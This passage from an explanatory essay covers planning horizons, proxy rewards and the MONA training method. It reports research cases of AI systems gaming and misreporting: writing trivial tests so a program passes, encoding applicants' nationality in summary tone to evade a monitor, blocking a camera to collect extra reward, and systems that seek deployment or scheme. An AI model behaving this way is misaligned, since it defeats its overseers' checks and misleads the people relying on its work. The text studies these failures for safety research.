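This is a problem for any proxy that needs a long horizon. A helper that knows little about a house may have to plan with a low γ to avoid acting on its own mistakes, but then it has little reason to start a job whose reward comes several steps later, like the greedy helper that wouldn't start clearing a path through the blocks.

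Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by testing each candidate on data the planner hasn't used, which worked well in their experiments. If the reward is a proxy, this method would select the γ that earns the most proxy reward, and that could be the value at which the helper blocks the hallway most reliably.

#### When the agent can't see everything

Lefebvre and Durand extended this analysis in 2025. They measure each policy's loss against the policy that remains best no matter how much further γ rises, and split that loss into bias and variance. Bias is the loss a short horizon would cause even with a perfect model, and variance is the additional loss from errors in the model.

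Their bounds on both parts are small when the agent's actions have little effect on what happens next, or when all states are about equally good. Jiang, Singh and Tewari had introduced these measures for planners with accurate models in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*. If actions have no effect on the next state, planning with γ = 0 loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand point out that this justifies treating each recommendation separately when today's recommendation doesn't affect tomorrow's result. A feed that changes what its readers enjoy doesn't meet that condition.

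Lefebvre and Durand then consider agents that see only part of the situation and have to act on a summary of what they have observed. Suppose a conversation is worth 10 to a person in a good mood and 2 to a person in a bad mood, but a helper can't tell which mood the person is in. If the two moods are equally likely, the helper has to value the conversation at 6 in both, and planning several steps ahead to reach the good mood doesn't help unless it can learn to tell the moods apart. They conclude that a shorter horizon might help, especially when the agent can't see the full state.

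This argument applies strongly to assistants because they rarely know a person's full situation. But it shows only that a short plan may do less harm than a long one based on bad information, and the long-term results still affect the person.

### Robots that practise in imagination

*DRILL* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how errors build up when robots practise inside a learned model of the world. The model predicts the next frame of video given an action, then uses that prediction to produce the frame after it. If it got each step right 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get 36% of 50-step sequences entirely right and 2% of 200-step ones.

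The usual method, WMPO, trains the world model to predict pixels accurately. Kang and colleagues tried two alternatives. DRILL-VWI gives more weight to errors in the situations and actions that matter most to the robot's learning. DRILL-IMG adjusts the world model so that a robot that practises in it does better in a separate, accurate simulator. These are the success rates on a set of long tasks, as percentages:

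| Imagined steps | WMPO | DRILL-VWI | DRILL-IMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.4 | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 64.2 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| 100 | 58.0 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
| 200 | 49.8 | 70.5 | 78.6 |

The best horizon depended on the method. WMPO did best at the shortest horizon in the table, DRILL-IMG did best at 100 steps, and DRILL-VWI did about equally well at 50 and 100. All three did worse at 200 than at 100. A designer who tested only WMPO would have concluded that imagining further ahead only makes performance worse.

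Pixel accuracy is a short-horizon proxy because it scores the model one frame at a time. Across five sets of tasks, DRILL-IMG's success rate was 13.1 percentage points higher than WMPO's, although its pixel errors were 17% larger. DRILL-IMG needed real outcomes from 30 runs in the accurate simulator for each update of the world model. When Kang and colleagues replaced these with imagined outcomes, the whole gain disappeared. They tested everything in simulation, so the best lengths for physical robots could be different.

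An agent also doesn't need to use the same horizon everywhere. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error its model accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable. A household helper built this way might plan many steps ahead in rooms it knows well and only a few in an unfamiliar garden.

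### A longer horizon that changed nothing

In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) studied a simulated bricklayer whose career can last 49 years, until age 65. Working hard earns more now but gradually damages the body, and the damage is modeled on the human knee. The career ends early if the worker does too little bricklaying over a five-year period.

Agents trained in this simulation lost the job at 27.8 on average. Maass and Janzen then let the training runs continue past the job loss, with a penalty for too little bricklaying, so that the agents could experience the later years. These agents lost the job earlier, at 24.7, because the policy tended to stop bricklaying entirely under the penalty.

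Next, they fixed how the worker divided time between tasks and let the agent choose only how hard to work. Every run then reached age 65, so they could vary the training horizon without careers ending early. They trained agents on the first 13, 20, 30 or all 49 years and tested them all on the full career.

At every horizon, six to eight of the ten runs ended in the same poor solution, in which the agent worked as hard as possible at the start and eased off later. This left the body with a final condition of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for careful planning with full knowledge of the simulation.

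Maass and Janzen trace this to the start of training. In the 49-year runs that ended badly, the agent had settled on maximum effort for the first year before 1% of training was over. In that year, hard work brings an immediate reward, and there is no damage yet to reduce that reward. The benefit of protecting the body depends on what the agent does in later years, and early in training those later choices are still close to random. For a simplified version of the problem, they prove that the first update should on average favour hard work, for horizons up to a certain length.

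When the agent started with low effort, four runs in ten avoided the poor solution, compared with two in ten before, but that difference could easily be chance. A simulated basketball career gave similar results. Final condition under the most common poor solution was 0.61 to 0.65 at all four training horizons, compared with 0.76 under careful planning. Both simulations share underlying code and use the same learning algorithm, and other algorithms might avoid the poor solutions.

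The horizon mattered a great deal here, but the agent had committed itself too early to benefit from a longer one. Someone who lengthened the horizon and saw no change in behaviour might wrongly conclude that the horizon doesn't matter for that objective.

### Episodes that stop too early

Most training episodes cover a single task. In *ATTNSR*, the language-model agents did text-based household, shopping and science tasks. Each episode had to fit into 32,768 tokens (roughly 25,000 words), with no limit on the number of turns. The mathematics tutors trained by Macina and colleagues had at most 22 turns. These are research projects, and large AI companies may use much longer episodes. But if an episode ends with the task, nothing that happens to the user next week can affect the reward.

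A helper that maximises options has no reason to start a slow task if the cut-off comes before the benefits outweigh the losses. Suppose a woman can reach four rooms, and a locked door keeps her from three more. Fetching the key takes the helper 15 steps, and it gets in her way during that time, so she can reach only three rooms. If the helper adds up the number of rooms she can reach at each of the T remaining steps, doing nothing gives 4T and fetching the key gives 45 + 7(T − 15). Fetching the key gives the higher total only if more than 20 steps remain. If the helper can tell that the episode will end sooner than that, it leaves the door locked.

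A cut-off can also shorten the look-ahead of a proxy that the helper learns from recorded runs. Suppose the proxy is effective empowerment with γ = 0.99, so the later state is 100 steps away on average. In a run of 200 steps, a look-ahead from step 150 would go past the end 60% of the time. The recording has no states beyond the end, so the helper can learn only about nearer effects.

A novelty bonus keeps rewarding familiar things if the count of past observations restarts with each short episode. Suppose N is that count and the bonus is again 1/√(N+1). An agent that stares at one wall for 100 steps earns 18.6. If the episode and the count restart every 10 steps, it earns 50.2 over the same 100 steps. The agent also never reaches anything more than 10 steps from where it starts.

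#### Adding a value for the time after the cut-off

The usual fix, as with the one-legged robot, is to add an estimate of the rewards that would have come after the episode ended. In the house, three extra rooms at every later step are worth up to 300 points at γ = 0.99, so the helper has a reason to fetch the key no matter how soon the episode ends.

This only partly fixes the problem, because the estimate comes from what happened during training. If every episode lasts a week, none includes the following spring, when the woman with the broken hip is weaker because the helper held every door. The estimate is therefore unlikely to include her loss of strength.

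Adding the value of later steps also extends any mistake in the proxy to those steps. In a one-step episode, the helper whose proxy counts the rooms within one move stands aside. When the value of later steps is added, it blocks the hallway whenever the discount factor γ is above one half, which reveals a flaw in the proxy that the short episode had hidden.

### Rewards for agents that can't plan far

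If a planner can look only a few steps ahead, its designer can change the reward instead of the horizon. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this with a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one of them, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears in another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

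The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead and counted any reward after that as zero. A worm could be up to eight steps away, so with a shorter look-ahead the bird sometimes saw no reward in any direction and moved at random.

Sorg and colleagues added a simple novelty bonus for taking actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current position. The bonus made the bird explore systematically until a worm came within range. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best mixture of the bonus and the reward for worms, then judged the result only by the number of worms eaten.

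At depth 0, the bonus made no difference, because the bird didn't plan and moved at random. At intermediate depths it helped a lot. In some cases, a bird with the mixed reward did at least as well as one that used the designer's own reward and planned two steps further ahead. From depth 8 onwards the advantage disappeared, because the bird could always see the worm in its plans.

So the bonus helped most when the bird could plan a little but not enough. This differs from cases where a proxy tracks the true reward better as the horizon grows. Here the agent could have used the true reward directly, and a long enough horizon made the proxy unnecessary.

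Planning further doesn't make up for missing information, though. In another experiment, the bird could plan without a depth limit but couldn't see the worm until it reached it. These are the average numbers of worms eaten per 10,000 steps:

| Bird | Worms |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Designer's own reward | 0.09 |
| Best mixture with the novelty bonus | 745 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 1,153 |

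The bird did far worse with the designer's reward alone than one that moved at random. The best mixture of rewards put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on worms.

A common alternative is to keep the reward and add a value for the last states the planner considers. Sorg, Singh and Lewis prove in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011) that, for many planners, changing the reward can reproduce the effect of any such value, but adding a value can't reproduce the effect of every change to the reward. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016), Guo, Singh and colleagues developed a way to learn a reward bonus for planners that play Atari games. Tessler and Mannor's method learns a substitute reward under which an agent with a short horizon does what is best for the whole task.

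This approach requires someone to measure the true reward while designing the substitute, which Sorg and colleagues could do by counting worms. If a designer instead tuned the bonus to raise users' ratings, the search would find whatever mixture raised ratings most, and a short-sighted agent would then pursue high ratings more effectively.

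## Optimising over short horizons with far-sighted approval

Some researchers would keep horizons short even if long ones were easy to train, because many dangerous strategies require early sacrifices for later benefits. A system that optimises only over the next few steps gains little from building up money or influence, or from behaving well for months so that people will trust it with more.

Suppose a woman can reach four rooms, and her helper's reward is the number of reachable rooms shown on a counter. The helper could spend ten steps rewiring the counter so that it always shows 100. It would get in her way while it worked, lowering the count to 3. Rewiring earns more total reward than standing still if the discount factor γ is above about 0.63. A helper that counts only the present step never starts, because 3 is less than 4.

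How short a horizon has to be depends on what the system can do. An hour is short for a household robot, but a very capable system might do serious harm in that time. Companies will also want AI systems to run factories and long experiments. People could split such jobs into short pieces and supervise each one, but competition would push them to automate the whole job. Training also doesn't directly set a system's goals, so the system might come to care about a longer period than the horizon used in training.

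The one-step helper also won't fetch a key that would open more rooms if fetching it reduces the count to 3 for a while.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the useful plans and lose the harmful ones. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

r(now) + γ × r(next step) + γ² × r(step after that) + …

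MONA looks for the action that maximises

rᴵ(now) + rᴬ(now)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in the future. Later rewards are not passed back to earlier actions.

If the overseer gives the helper 2 points for each step towards the key, each step is worth 3 + 2 = 5, compared with 4 for standing still, so the helper fetches the key. A step towards rewiring the counter is worth 3 plus the points the overseer gives it. If she sees no use in the step, she gives it none, even if she doesn't suspect tampering, and the helper has no reason to continue because standing still is worth more.

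In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight that comes from optimisation and foresight that comes from the reward. Optimisation can produce plans that nobody understands, but an overseer rewards only plans that make sense to her.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in an undesired way that needs at least two steps working together. Farquhar and colleagues use a diagram of which quantities affect which to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

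The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. MONA therefore does not prevent flattery, which takes only one step. Ordinary chatbot training already resembles MONA in that people rate single responses.

### Writing tests and reviewing loans

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected the first step.

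In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded for getting the program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The true reward was how well the program did on separate, high-quality tests.

Ordinary training produced a high proxy score and a low true reward. On a list-sorting problem, the model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA produced a lower proxy score and a higher true reward.

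In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA didn't also lead to easy tests, since those are correct too. Lindner replied that nothing in MONA's training favours easy tests, and that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers didn't test a version that rewarded correctness alone. The higher scores for thorough tests can't explain the whole result, because ordinary training used the same scoring model, but MONA might do worse with an evaluator that didn't favour thorough tests.

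The setting was also artificial. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

In the other task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.4.

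The model trained in the ordinary way scored close to 1 and almost never triggered the monitor. Its summaries described the same facts more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and it then based its decisions on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

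In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and ordinary training still produced the hidden code, so the penalty did not cause the hiding. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

### Varying the horizon

The third experiment used a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so their true reward was 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. An agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in, which earned 2 points on the proxy and 0 in true reward. (Each step also cost 0.01 points.)

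Farquhar and colleagues set the approval for each action equal to the future reward that a well-behaved agent, which only ever pushes in one box, could expect afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help such an agent, so that action received no extra approval.

With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended when it optimised over one step. As the optimisation horizon increased from 1 step to the full 50, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few steps and eventually from all of them.

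When the overseer's approval contained random errors, the agent often failed at the task with a one-step horizon and needed a longer one to compensate. Horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced good behaviour, Lindner said in his interview with Filan. The lower end of this range depends on the quality of the approval. The upper end depends on how many steps the exploit takes, so longer horizons remained safe when blocking the camera required more boxes. A designer usually won't know how long the shortest exploit is, so she would have to guess the upper end cautiously.

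#### When a longer horizon earns less

A longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with two paths whose totals are 91 and −91. With the step rewards that Lindner recalled from memory, it works like this:

| Steps counted | Upper path (1, −10, 100) | Lower path (−1, 10, −100) | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Lower |
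| 3 | 91 | −91 | Upper |

The one-step agent gets the best result by luck, but a short-sighted agent can also stumble on a long exploit. If the first nine steps of rewiring the counter look like dusting, the overseer may approve of each one. The tenth step then makes the counter show 100 immediately, so even a one-step helper has a reason to take it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that MONA prevents multi-step exploits, though they think an agent is much less likely to find one by accident than by planning.

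### Approval that depends on outcomes

Letting an overseer check what actually happens can make her approval less reliable. In the loan task, the hidden code came back when the researchers based approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy towards the right answer, and the approval rewarded it for the result.

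MONA therefore conflicts with the use of hindsight ratings, which corrected a chatbot's lies in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues. In that experiment, one dishonest answer caused the harm, and learning the outcome exposed it. In the loan task, the outcome looked excellent, but the agent had achieved it in the wrong way. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for very capable future systems, it would be safer to judge actions by foresight and deal with single-step deception by other means.

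They describe a range of ways to produce approval. At the cautious end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. A less restrictive overseer assumes the agent will carry on, and judges how useful the action looks without seeing what follows. At the other extreme, she waits for the final reward and passes it back to each action, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

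### How far the overseer's foresight goes

An agent trained this way can do better than its overseer. Suppose she can estimate exactly how much reward she would earn if she took over after each possible action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises immediate reward plus this estimate earns at least as much as she would. This is because at every step it picks the action she would find most useful, even if she wouldn't have thought of it.

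A MONA agent may miss plans that its overseer couldn't complete. If one action would let her earn 10 points and another would let her earn 8, the agent takes the first, even if a better player could earn 20 after the second. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first, but they later recognised it as brilliant. A MONA agent would have had difficulty learning it, because a human overseer would not have predicted its value.

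Filan doubts that this is a good example. He recalls that Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and thinks a top player might have given it a high score. He suggests training a Go program with approval from another program that plays like a strong amateur, to see how far the first can surpass the second. That would measure how much performance MONA gives up much better than arguing about one move.

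A more worrying possibility is that the overseer correctly predicts a high reward but not how the agent will get it. For example, she might approve of setting up a company because she can tell it will be profitable, without realising that the profits will come from fraud. She could reject the plan if she also foresaw the fraud, and would give it no credit if she foresaw neither the fraud nor the profits. Lindner agreed that an overseer could make this mistake, especially if she relied on a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. He thought it less likely when a person imagines for herself how a plan will unfold.

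AI forecasters could create the same problem. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to pick the better of two research ideas and rewarded for giving the right answer in the right format. Late in training, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and produced only nine tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, yet its reward recovered to about its earlier level. An overseer relying on such a forecast would get a verdict without reasons, so she couldn't tell whether the idea was likely to succeed for a reason she would approve of.

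### A learned overseer

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal approval in the camera experiment with approval from simple statistical models. One model predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to tampering. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The first two columns below come from data that the original researchers released, and the third is Heath's best run with a learned overseer:

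| Result | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampers with the camera | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaves as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never tampered, but it usually failed to do anything useful. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to tamper. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the tampering back, so the 0% in the last column is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

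### The goals a trained system ends up with

MONA removes an incentive from training, but a system may already have goals of its own. Farquhar and colleagues note that such a system might pursue a long plan that its training never rewarded.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses systems that want to do well by the standards of their training. One might want high reward in the current episode, while another might want to be deployed, whatever its reward. The second has a reason to plan beyond any single step, even if its training scored one step at a time. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers such systems safer in many ways than ones that scheme against people in the classic sense, but still a substantial concern. A short training horizon therefore gives some protection against long-term scheming, but it doesn't prove that the system has only short-term goals.

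### Judging options one step at a time

MONA requires the evaluator, rather than the optimiser, to be far-sighted. If the aim is to keep a person's options open, the evaluator has to judge at every step how an action will affect what that person can do much later. The evaluators in these experiments were language models, statistical models and exact calculations, so the results don't show how well people would make these judgements.

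The difficulty depends partly on whether actions can be undone. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a step a person can retrace changes her total future reward by at most about 1 point, while the traveller's one-way choice at the fork changes it by about 25 on average.

If an overseer's estimates are typically off by 5 points in either direction, she picks the better of two actions 56% of the time when their values differ by 1 point, and almost always when they differ by 25. She could therefore judge irreversible choices well but everyday ones poorly.

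Random errors like these tend to cancel out over many steps, but consistent ones add up. Lindner told Filan that random noise is fairly harmless, and that it is an open question whether some consistent bias could reward the early steps of an exploit. Such a bias could also cause harm without any exploit. For example, an overseer who overlooked the value of exercise would approve every time the helper held a door for the woman with the broken hip.

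An overseer can also have the wrong aim. If the overseer approves of whatever leaves the traveller with the most empowerment, even a helper that looks only one step ahead will keep the traveller waiting at the junction forever. To approve of letting the traveller leave, the overseer has to know that living in a town the traveller likes is worth more to her than still being able to choose.
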